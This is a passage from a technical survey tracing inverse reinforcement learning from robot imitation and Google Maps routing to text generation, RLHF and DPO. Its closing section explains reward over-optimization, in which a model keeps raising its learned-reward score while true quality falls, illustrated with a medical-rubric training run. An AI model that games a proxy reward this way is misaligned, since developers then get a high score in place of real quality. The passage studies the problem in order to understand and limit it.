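Ho and Ermon's analysis uses a policy's occupancy measure, which is the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. In the 2008 derivation, the reward weights were the multipliers of the feature constraints. Ho and Ermon instead gave every state-action pair its own constraint, which requires the learner's occupancy measure to equal the expert's for that pair. The multipliers that enforce these constraints form a reward with a separate value for each pair, and the resulting policy matches the expert's exactly.

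An exact match is not useful with limited data, since the learner would have to avoid every state missing from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon proved that penalizing some rewards more than others relaxes the constraints, and that each penalty corresponds to a different distance between the two occupancy measures. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features gives the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng. GAIL's penalty gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adds the KL divergences of both distributions from their average. It is always finite, unlike the KL divergence between the two distributions.

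GAIL estimates this divergence by training an ordinary discriminator to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the learner's, which avoids estimating a partition function. The policy earns more reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

In simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure walk, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on the Reacher task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the expert from the true reward had taken. That is acceptable in simulation but could be prohibitive for a real robot.

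GAIL returns a policy but no reusable reward. When training succeeds, the policy's behavior matches the expert's, so an ordinary discriminator cannot distinguish the two and outputs 0.5 for every state and action.

### Removing the shaping

The modified discriminator does keep a reward, but it scores whole trajectories. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran what they believed was the first test of this discriminator, and it failed on every task except balancing a pendulum. They found that a discriminator that scores whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy little guidance.

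The obvious repair is to score one action at a time, with

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)} .$$

When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is ½ everywhere, so $f(s,a)$ must equal $\log \pi_E(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the expert's policy. Cao and colleagues' formula gives the same reward when the value function is zero. This reward explains the driver's choices perfectly, but only by rewarding whatever the driver did on the old roads.

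Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward $g$ and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The method, called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses neural networks for both $g$ and $h$. Because $g$ takes only the current state as input, it cannot record which action the expert chose, so $h$ has to represent that information. If the true reward depends only on the state and actions have deterministic outcomes, $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant and $h$ recovers the soft value function.

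Another condition concerns how states connect. Suppose a robot on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square at every step, so it alternates between black and white. A reward that depends only on the state can still contain some shaping here, because the colour of the current square determines the colour of the next. A bonus for black squares and a matching penalty for white ones would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. If the robot later became able to stand still, it would stop on a black square and collect the bonus forever. Letting the demonstrator stand still from the start removes this ambiguity.

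In the first transfer test, Fu and colleagues generated random environments, each with 16 states and a reward of 1 in a single state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward exactly, and the learned reward still led to the best behaviour after they changed the transition probabilities. When $g$ could also depend on the action, the learned reward led to behaviour barely better than random in the changed environment.

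In the next test, the wall in a maze moved after training, so an agent that had learned to go round the left side had to go round the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The other learned rewards encouraged the old path, which was blocked.

For the third test, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The table gives average scores with the damaged body, over five runs.

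| What carried over to the damaged robot | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GAIL's policy | −58.8 |
| Reward from the whole-trajectory discriminator, state-only | −43.4 |
| Reward from AIRL, state-only | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

Trained on AIRL's reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl forward on its two good legs, which no demonstration had shown. Of these results, this is the clearest evidence for inferring rewards, because a copied policy could not have adapted. But a robot trained on the true reward scored more than twice as high.

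Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same between training and testing. On Half-Cheetah, a benchmark with a running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only reward. A state-only reward cannot express preferences about the actions themselves, such as avoiding effort. When the reward could depend on actions, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL, so learning a reward did not make imitation worse.

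### One function in place of two

Adversarial training is unstable because each network keeps changing the other's task. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the game by learning only the soft value $Q(s,a)$ of each action. The soft Bellman equations already give the policy from $Q$. Rearranging them also gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] .$$

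In the network of three routes, taking the exit has a soft value of −0.29, and so does the junction it leads to. The reward for taking the exit is the difference between the two values, which is zero, as it should be. Every $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward in this way, so searching over $Q$ also searches over rewards, and the best policy for each reward follows directly from its $Q$.

Earlier methods compared the reward in the demonstrations with the most that any policy could earn, including the entropy bonus. Finding that maximum required reinforcement learning. In terms of $Q$, it is just the soft value of the starting state, so the objective becomes

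$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The first average is over the demonstrations, and $\phi$ is a function that discourages extreme rewards, for example by subtracting a multiple of their square. The factor $1-\gamma$ puts both terms on the same scale. The partition function is still present, since $V(s_0)$ is its logarithm when outcomes are certain and there is no discounting. But computing $V$ now requires only a sum over the actions in one state, which is easy if there are few of them. The objective is concave in $Q$, so every local maximum is global, but this is no longer guaranteed when a neural network represents $Q$.

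When actions are continuous, such as the torques of a motor, the sum becomes an integral that the program usually cannot compute, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network to approximate it. There are two networks again, but they are no longer trained against each other, because the policy only has to follow $Q$.

A version of the method learns from the demonstrations alone, without any practice. With the squared penalty, its loss is

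$$-\mathbb{E}_E\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big] + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

Since $Q - V$ is the log-probability of the expert's action, the first term is behaviour cloning. Cloning leaves the value of each state undetermined. The second term settles it by preferring small rewards, and because it involves the next state, it brings in information about what actions lead to. (Researchers later applied the method to language models.)

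With one demonstration of each task, IQ-Learn came close to expert performance on five simulated robots. On the humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. GAIL matched an expert on the humanoid in Ho and Ermon's own experiments, so the comparison is better evidence about learning from one demonstration than about GAIL in general. In the video game Space Invaders, IQ-Learn reached expert performance with 20 demonstrations.

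On a hopping robot called Hopper, the recovered reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one, but this does not make the reward portable. The preference for small rewards need not lead to the true one, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and so cannot simply be reused elsewhere. They also describe a state-only variant. For a robot whose body may change, AIRL's transfer experiments are better evidence than a high correlation in the original environment.

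### Two hundred million road segments

Google's researchers later applied the method at a much larger scale to route recommendation, the problem it began with. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* had used about 300,000 road segments. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a model of the world's roads with 200 million states, trained on 110 million trips recorded over two weeks from people using the app's navigation. Training took 1.4 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor would do in 1.4 years.

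At this scale, learning a reward is more practical than learning a policy. A policy depends on the driver's destination, so a complete table of policies would need a separate set of entries for each of 200 million destinations. A table of rewards needs only one entry for each turn from one road segment to the next. Google can compute all the rewards in advance, store them and use an ordinary route planner to find the best path for each request.

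Several shortcuts made training possible:

- The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. A model trained on one region did worse in others, which suggests that preferences differ between places.
- They merged consecutive segments wherever the driver had no choice of turn, and split the few junctions with many exits so that the data fit into smaller tables. This made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on the quality of the routes.
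- They started the backward pass from the reward of the best path from each segment, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. In the small network, this means starting the junction at −0.69 instead of minus infinity, which is closer to its soft value of −0.29. Training sped up by 16%.
- They summed over all possible choices for only the first few steps and assumed that the driver follows the best path after that.

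The last shortcut, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, links three older methods. It is the maximum-entropy model with an unlimited number of steps, the action-based model of 2007 with one step, and a form of maximum margin planning with none. Ten steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy model. Limiting the number of steps also keeps $Z$ from becoming infinite, a problem that had made training unstable when rewards came close to zero.

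The researchers compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas. The table shows the percentage of car trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the driver's.

| Training method | Linear reward | Neural network | One reward per segment | Network plus one reward per segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Action-based | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
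| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| Limited horizon | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

For comparison, the fastest route was right on 40.3% of trips, and adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised that to 42.7%.

The choice of reward mattered more than the choice of method. Giving each road segment its own adjustable reward added about four percentage points to the maximum-entropy model, while replacing the linear reward with a neural network added only 0.2. The limited-horizon method beat maximum entropy by 0.2 points in the last column, and the researchers counted differences as significant at a p-value below 0.122, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. The 2008 argument about label bias also mattered little here. The action-based model was 0.2 points behind maximum entropy for cars and 0.6 points ahead for mopeds and other two-wheelers.

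Worldwide, the final model was right on 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with penalties. The paper reports this 6.8-percentage-point difference as a gain of 15.9%, which is relative to the baseline. For two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24.1%, measured only in the nine test areas because worldwide data were not available. Drivers who use navigation have usually seen a suggested route, so the recorded trips may reflect Google's earlier recommendations as well as the drivers' own preferences.

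Some of the improvement came from compensating for errors in the map data. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, so the older system sent people on a long detour. The new model learned a large positive adjustment for the gated segment, which cancelled the mistaken penalty.

Potential shaping does no harm in this application, because it changes the total reward of every route between the same two places by the same amount, even if a road closes. The model can't learn a separate segment reward for a newly built road, because there are no recorded trips on it, so it has to rely on the part of the reward that comes from general features, such as the surface and the speed limit.

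## First attempts to apply the method to text, 2017 to 2023

Text generation fits easily into the decision process described in the earlier sections. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The effect of adding a token is known in advance, whereas a robot arm has to be trained by trial to predict what happens when, for example, a plate touches a rack.

The method is hard to apply to text because the number of possible texts is so large. A driver has perhaps three turns at a junction, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 actions at every step. An answer of 100 tokens therefore has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. On a road network, many paths run through the same junction, so the backward pass can reuse that junction's sum. In text, only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so there are about as many states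 as texts and the backward pass saves no computation. A learner also rarely sees the same long prefix twice, so it has to rely on a neural network to generalize from one prefix to another.

### Exposure bias

In ordinary next-token training, a model predicts each token from the human-written text before it. When it generates text, it reads its own output instead. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that this mismatch, which researchers call exposure bias, could make errors accumulate quickly. As *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) explains, the model assigns probabilities to wrong words during training but never has to continue from one. The cloned driver who misses the motorway exit has the same problem. For example, people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so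 a model that has just done so has had little training in what to do next, and may write it a third time.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied Ross and Bagnell's bound to next-token training. If the average error per token on human text is $\epsilon$, the total error over $T$ generated tokens lies between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. They measured the total error for the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), which continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages from the first 50 tokens up to a length of 512. The error grew almost with the square of the length. It was 61% higher than it would be if errors did not accumulate when the model always picked the most probable token, and 39% higher when the model sampled from its probabilities. But they measured error against another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, whose probabilities for strange text may also be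 unreliable.

Other researchers found less of a problem. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports a limited loss of quality that did not grow with prefix length, and suggests that models can recover from their own mistakes. Yann LeCun revived the worry in 2023, arguing that if each token is wrong with probability $e$, an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 0.1%, 37% of 1,000-token answers would be entirely right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that later text depends more on some tokens than on others. If only one token in ten could spoil the answer, the same error rate would leave 90% of these answers sound.

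A theorem by Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, bears on whether a judge can add anything to next-token training. Suppose the judge is a program that reads $k$ tokens at a time and flags the model's text more often than human text, by a margin $\alpha$. Let $d$ be 1 if it flags a continuation and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the model's probability for suitably chosen blocks of $k$ tokens by $e^{-\alpha d}$, and rescaling, lowers the average next-token loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. This is the exponential form of 2008, with a flag as a negative reward. So if a large enough model cannot reduce its next-token loss much further, no small program of this kind can tell its text from human text. The theorem concerns recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, and assumes that training finds the minimum loss. It covers continuations of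 human-written prefixes, not of the model's own. The small models of 2017 were far from any such minimum, so a judge could still find many differences between their text and human text.

### A learned judge in place of a metric

Bengio and colleagues' own remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaces the previous human-written token with one generated by the model during training. It helped them win an image-captioning competition in 2015. However, the target word stays the same even when the words before it change. If the human sentence is "she drank black coffee" and the model has written "coffee" after "drank", the target for the next word is still "coffee", so the model is trained to write "she drank coffee coffee".

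*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* instead lets the model write complete texts and rewards the model according to a metric such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a text shares with reference texts. This suits translation, where a reference translation is a reasonable standard, but there is no comparable metric for how good a poem is.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, replaced the metric with a discriminator that learns to tell human text from generated text. In image generation, the discriminator can tell the generator how to adjust each pixel slightly, but no token is slightly different from "cat". Yu and colleagues therefore treated the generator as a policy and the discriminator's probability $D$ that a finished text is real as its reward. The gradient is

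$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\; Q(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $Q$ is the average reward that follows from choosing token $a_t$. To estimate it, the program completes the text several times from that point with the current model and averages the discriminator's scores. Training starts with ordinary next-token prediction and then alternates between the two networks.

Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on data from a known source, a recurrent network with random weights. This network generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens, then scored each trained model's output by its average negative log-probability, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, next-token training 9.04 and scheduled sampling 8.99. In a second test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether each of 60 poems was written by a person. They judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human-written,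 compared with 42% of those from next-token training and 60% of the real ones. However, training was delicate because the discriminator fell behind and its rewards became misleading if the generator took too many steps between discriminator updates.

The reward also does not favor varied output, because the best policy against a fixed discriminator is to write the single highest-scoring text every time.

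### The maximum-entropy form on text

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by applying the 2008 model to text directly. They assumed that human texts come from the distribution $p(\tau) = e^{R(\tau)}/Z$, where $R$ is the sum of a learned reward for each token. The generator $q$ maximizes reward plus entropy, which keeps it from concentrating on one text:

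$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(\tau)] + H(q) = -D(q\,\|\,p) + \log Z .$$

Shi and colleagues' method is essentially guided cost learning with a text generator in place of the robot, so it weights each generated text in proportion to $e^{R(\tau)}/q(\tau)$ when it adjusts the reward. They weighted only generated texts, whereas Finn and colleagues had to add demonstrations to the samples.

These weights become a problem as texts get longer. Suppose each token adds an independent amount to the logarithm of the weight, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 1,000 samples of 20 tokens are only as useful as about seven equally weighted samples. At 100 tokens, it takes about 70 billion samples to match one equally weighted sample. Shi and colleagues worked with sequences of at most 40 tokens.

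On the oracle test, Shi and colleagues' model scored 6.91, slightly better than LeakGAN, a system that passes information from inside the discriminator to the generator, which scored 7.04. They also trained on 80,000 image captions and measured BLEU in both directions. Scoring generated captions against real ones measures quality. Scoring real captions against generated ones measures diversity, because a model that produces only a few kinds of caption will match few of the real ones. Using sequences of up to four words, LeakGAN scored 0.70 for quality, higher than real captions at 0.60, but only 0.55 for diversity. Shi and colleagues' model scored 0.59 for quality and 0.66 for diversity.

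People judged 55% of the inverse reinforcement learning model's captions to be human-written, compared with 54% for LeakGAN and 73% for real captions. With only 20 captions per method, the one-point difference between the two models is not meaningful. For film reviews, the figures were 46% for the model and 39% for LeakGAN. The generator still needed next-token training first, and the results depended on how long that training lasted.

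Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, used a related form of the method to fill in sentence templates. They defined the target distribution by multiplying the exponentiated reward by the text's probability under an existing generator, $p_\theta$, and drew their samples from that generator. The $p_\theta$ in the target cancels the one in the sampling correction, so the weights on the samples depend only on the reward.

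### The temperature critique

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, pointed out that ordinary models have a simple control for trading diversity against quality. Before turning its scores for the next token into probabilities, a program can divide them by a sampling temperature. Values below 1 favour the likelier tokens. Researchers had compared their adversarial systems with next-token models at a temperature of 1, although adversarial training itself makes a generator's output less varied. Lowering the temperature was enough to win the oracle test:

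| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Shi and colleagues | 6.91 |
| Next-token training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Next-token training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Next-token training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The last two scores are better than the 5.75 that Shi and colleagues report for the oracle's own sequences. At the lowest temperature, the model writes one sequence over and over, so the test rewards the failure that Shi and colleagues were trying to prevent.

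Caccia and colleagues proposed measuring quality and diversity at many temperatures and comparing the resulting curves. They built an adversarial system that combined the best published tricks, including an entropy bonus, and tried 300 configurations of it. The next-token model had a sixth as many trials but still produced better text at every level of diversity. The best adversarial models had long next-token training followed by a very low learning rate, so adversarial training changed them least. On news text, next-token training at a temperature of 0.8 also beat LeakGAN's published results on both quality and diversity. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the attempts to correct it. However, they quoted only the published quality score for Shi and colleagues' model, so they did not test its reported gain in diversity in the same way.

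Sampling temperature differs slightly from the temperature in the soft Bellman equations. In the network of three routes, halving the temperature of the whole-path distribution changes the shares from 4:2:1 to 16:4:1, which gives the best route 76%. Halving it separately at each junction, as sampling temperature does at each token, gives that route only 64%, because the probabilities at home are not adjusted for the change at the later junction. Caccia and colleagues noted this bias, but adjusting the distribution over whole texts requires a sum over all possible texts.

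*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later used the same kind of temperature comparison and found a much smaller gap between adversarial and next-token training. Its adversarial model was slightly better on one measure of global consistency but worse on local consistency.

### What pretrained models fixed

Earlier adversarial systems for text had weak generators, unstable judges and a reward that scored only finished texts. In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) tested how much large pretrained models would help. Their generator was GPT-2, and their judge started from RoBERTa, a pretrained model of similar size suited to classifying text. The judge compares a human answer and a generated answer to the same prompt and assigns each a probability of being the real one, with the two probabilities summing to 1. The generated answer's probability is its reward. The method is a version of GAIL,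 which had been used to train simulated robots.

Wu and colleagues compared it with GPT-2 after ordinary fine-tuning, at a temperature of 0.8. For each task, five people judged each of 100 pairs of texts:

| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred ordinary fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Sentence from three given words | 59.6% | 34.6% |
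| Story ending | 60.5% | 23.4% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. Both are on the tasks with a prompt, where the judge can check whether an answer fits. The outputs were also short, averaging about 11 words in the training data.

Most of the judge's accuracy came from pretraining. Wu and colleagues had it choose between a sensible and a wrong ending for stories from a separate test, and the pretrained judge was right 79.1% of the time. A judge that started from random weights was right 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. On the three-word task, training GPT-2 against the judge that started from random weights gave slightly lower BLEU than ordinary fine-tuning, while training it against the pretrained judge gave slightly higher BLEU.

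Training remained unstable even with better models. SeqGAN's method diverged when used with a pretrained generator. TextGAIL also diverged without proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update moves the policy. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts human text) rose from 15 to 133 when no human texts were mixed in with the generator's own samples. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still had to start GAIL from a model trained on next-token prediction and keep the next-token loss as an extra term.

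The reward was still a single score per text. Wu and colleagues suspected that this signal was worse for longer texts, which would explain why they found no clear gain on news sentences. A single score has not proved to be a fundamental barrier, since Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues successfully trained reasoning models with one score per answer, though from much stronger judges, in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026).

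### A backspace key

Cundy and Ermon (2023) dropped the discriminator and adapted IQ-Learn to text in *SequenceMatch*. A language model already computes a score for every possible next token, and they treated these scores as the soft values of actions, which determine the reward, as in IQ-Learn.

Their objective compares human texts with texts generated by the model, so it also affects how the model continues text unlike its training data. Next-token training doesn't directly teach the model what to do in those cases. The objective still requires sampling from the model, but the program can store and reuse samples.

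A better objective doesn't help if the text a model has generated has no good continuation, so Cundy and Ermon added an action that deletes the last token. This changes the decision process by letting the model return to an earlier state. Human texts contain no deletions, so the researchers occasionally inserted a random token followed by a backspace into the training texts.

To compare SequenceMatch with next-token training, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,000 arithmetic questions. SequenceMatch produced more correct answers on the test questions, but the gain was small unless the training data included inserted errors. In four examples where the researchers put wrong digits into a partial answer, the model deleted them every time. Its final answer was correct in two of the four (three, according to the paper's caption).

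Cundy and Ermon evaluated SequenceMatch on web text using MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text and has a best score of 1. SequenceMatch scored 0.91, compared with 0.85 for next-token training. Adding only the backspace to next-token training gave 0.84, so the backspace alone does not explain the gain. A simpler method that penalizes repetition scored 0.89, within the margin of error of SequenceMatch's score.

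## Why language models are held to a reference model instead of maximum entropy

Shi and colleagues rewarded entropy to keep their text generator's output varied. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually penalize KL divergence from a reference model instead, normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The two objectives have solutions of nearly the same form, but they behave very differently when each step offers 100,000 possible tokens.

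### Tilting the reference model

Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with the complete response $y$. For each prompt, the usual objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of each unit of divergence. To solve it, define the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

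If we solve this definition for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, the objective becomes $-\beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to one.

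If the reference model gives each of $N$ possible responses the same probability, the divergence from it is $\log N - H(\pi)$. Penalizing divergence is then the same as rewarding entropy, and the solution is the exponential form from 2008. Hu and colleagues pointed this out in 2018. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in economics, the same formula describes people who lose utility when they depart from a default choice.

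Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Best policy with KL penalty | Best policy with entropy bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 1 | 60% | 80.3% | 57.6% |
| Sydney | 0 | 39.9% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| A string of random letters | 0 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 21.2% |

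A wrong city and random letters get the same reward, so the entropy bonus makes them equally likely. If we add 1,000 more random strings to the list, the entropy-based policy outputs "Canberra" only 0.3% of the time. With the KL penalty, adding them doesn't change the probability of "Canberra", as long as the reference model still gives all the random strings a combined probability of 0.1%.

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) splits the KL penalty into two parts:

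$$-\beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)].$$

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a reward for text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Training with it is therefore maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with an added reward for plausible language. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the two parts separate weights, $\zeta$ for entropy and $\gamma$ for the reference term, and derives a solution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma/\zeta}\, e^{r/\zeta}$. Equal weights give the usual solution, a $\gamma$ smaller than $\zeta$ flattens the reference model's distribution, and a $\gamma$ of zero gives the maximum-entropy solution.

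The reference model also limits which responses training can make likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Language models rarely give a token exactly zero probability, but the probability of a long response can be so small that no realistic reward would make it likely.

### Reading the reward off the policy

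In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a network learns a reward from the comparisons, and the language model then trains on that reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward network. They rearranged the solution above:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

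Every policy is therefore the best one for some reward, and we can calculate that reward from how much training changed each response's probability. In the example, "Canberra" rose from 60% to 80.3%, so its log-ratio (the difference in brackets) is 0.29, while the log-ratio for "Sydney" is −0.71. The two differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. Adding $\log Z$, which is 0.71, to each log-ratio gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

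Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible responses, but comparisons do not need it. The Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF commonly uses, sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, with the same S-shaped function $\sigma$ as in the discriminators above. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is an ordinary classification loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. If $\ell(y)$ stands for the log-ratio of response $y$, the loss is

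$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big).$$

This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one at each training step, giving more weight to pairs that the current model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed RLHF with PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

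Because $Z(x)$ cancels, adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy. This is the only form of potential shaping left when the reward applies only to complete responses. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, but not whether the responses to one prompt are better than the responses to another. Zeng and colleagues note that knowing the true reward of one response to each prompt would be enough to determine the rewards of all the others.

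### One good token and 100,000 bad ones

Under the soft Bellman equations, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by the temperature. Suppose that one good action competes with $N$ equally bad ones, and that the good one is worth $g$ temperatures more. The bad actions together have probability

$$\frac{N e^{-g}}{1 + N e^{-g}},$$

which equals 1% when $g = \log(99N)$. For a driver with three bad turns at a junction, that is a gap of 5.7 temperatures. For a language model with 100,000 bad tokens, it is 16.1. (Llama 3, an open language model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.)

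An error rate of 1% per step might be acceptable for a driver who passes 20 junctions, but it is far too high for text, because a 500-token answer would have no bad tokens only 0.7% of the time. For 99% of such answers to have no bad tokens, the gap between good and bad tokens must be 22.3 times the temperature at every step.

Gaps of this size are possible, since the required gap grows only with the logarithm of $N$ and we could lower the temperature to reach it. But a lower temperature also magnifies differences between acceptable tokens. If bad tokens score 5 points lower than good ones, a gap of 22.3 times the temperature requires a temperature of 0.22. Two good wordings that differ by 1 point then have odds of about 87 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1, so most of the variety the entropy term was supposed to preserve is lost. A learned reward must also separate every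 bad token from the good ones by this gap in every context, including many that never appeared in its training data.

With a reference model, the effect of bad tokens depends on their combined probability under that model, not on how many there are. If the reference model picks a bad token once in 50,000 steps, about 99% of 500-token answers contain no bad tokens, even when the reward scores all tokens alike.

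Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derived a bound on how far an entropy-regularized policy can fall short of the best one. It includes the term

$$\lambda\log\frac{\text{number of possible responses}}{\text{number of optimal responses}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy. The term grows in proportion to the length of the response and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal and gave no benefit when only one or five were.

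These calculations describe where training would end if it ran until the objective stopped improving. In practice, training starts from pretrained weights, which already make nearly all bad tokens unlikely, so a few hundred steps with a small entropy bonus may never bring the model near that point.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

The other reason for a reference model is that learned rewards contain errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward over-optimization as a model's score on a learned reward continuing to rise while the model's actual quality stops improving and eventually falls. Researchers call the learned reward the proxy. To measure true quality cheaply, they often use a larger "gold" reward model instead of human judges.

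*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a typical case, in which a model was trained on medical questions against a written scoring rubric. The proxy and gold scores rose together for about 240 steps. The gold score, measured on a different set of medical questions, then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the model was worse than at step 240.

An imperfect proxy does not always lead to this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every response too high by the same amount. It still ranks all responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring ones does no harm. Errors matter when they affect the responses that optimization favors. In the analysis of *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly and misjudged the rest still came close to the best possible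 result at moderate divergence from the reference model. A proxy with errors at the top looked acceptable at first, but response quality collapsed as the model moved further from the reference.

How far it is safe to move depends on the data behind the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that the gold score at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and later falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, extended this to the number of comparisons, $M$. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. The gain over the reference model from a divergence of $K$ is then at most

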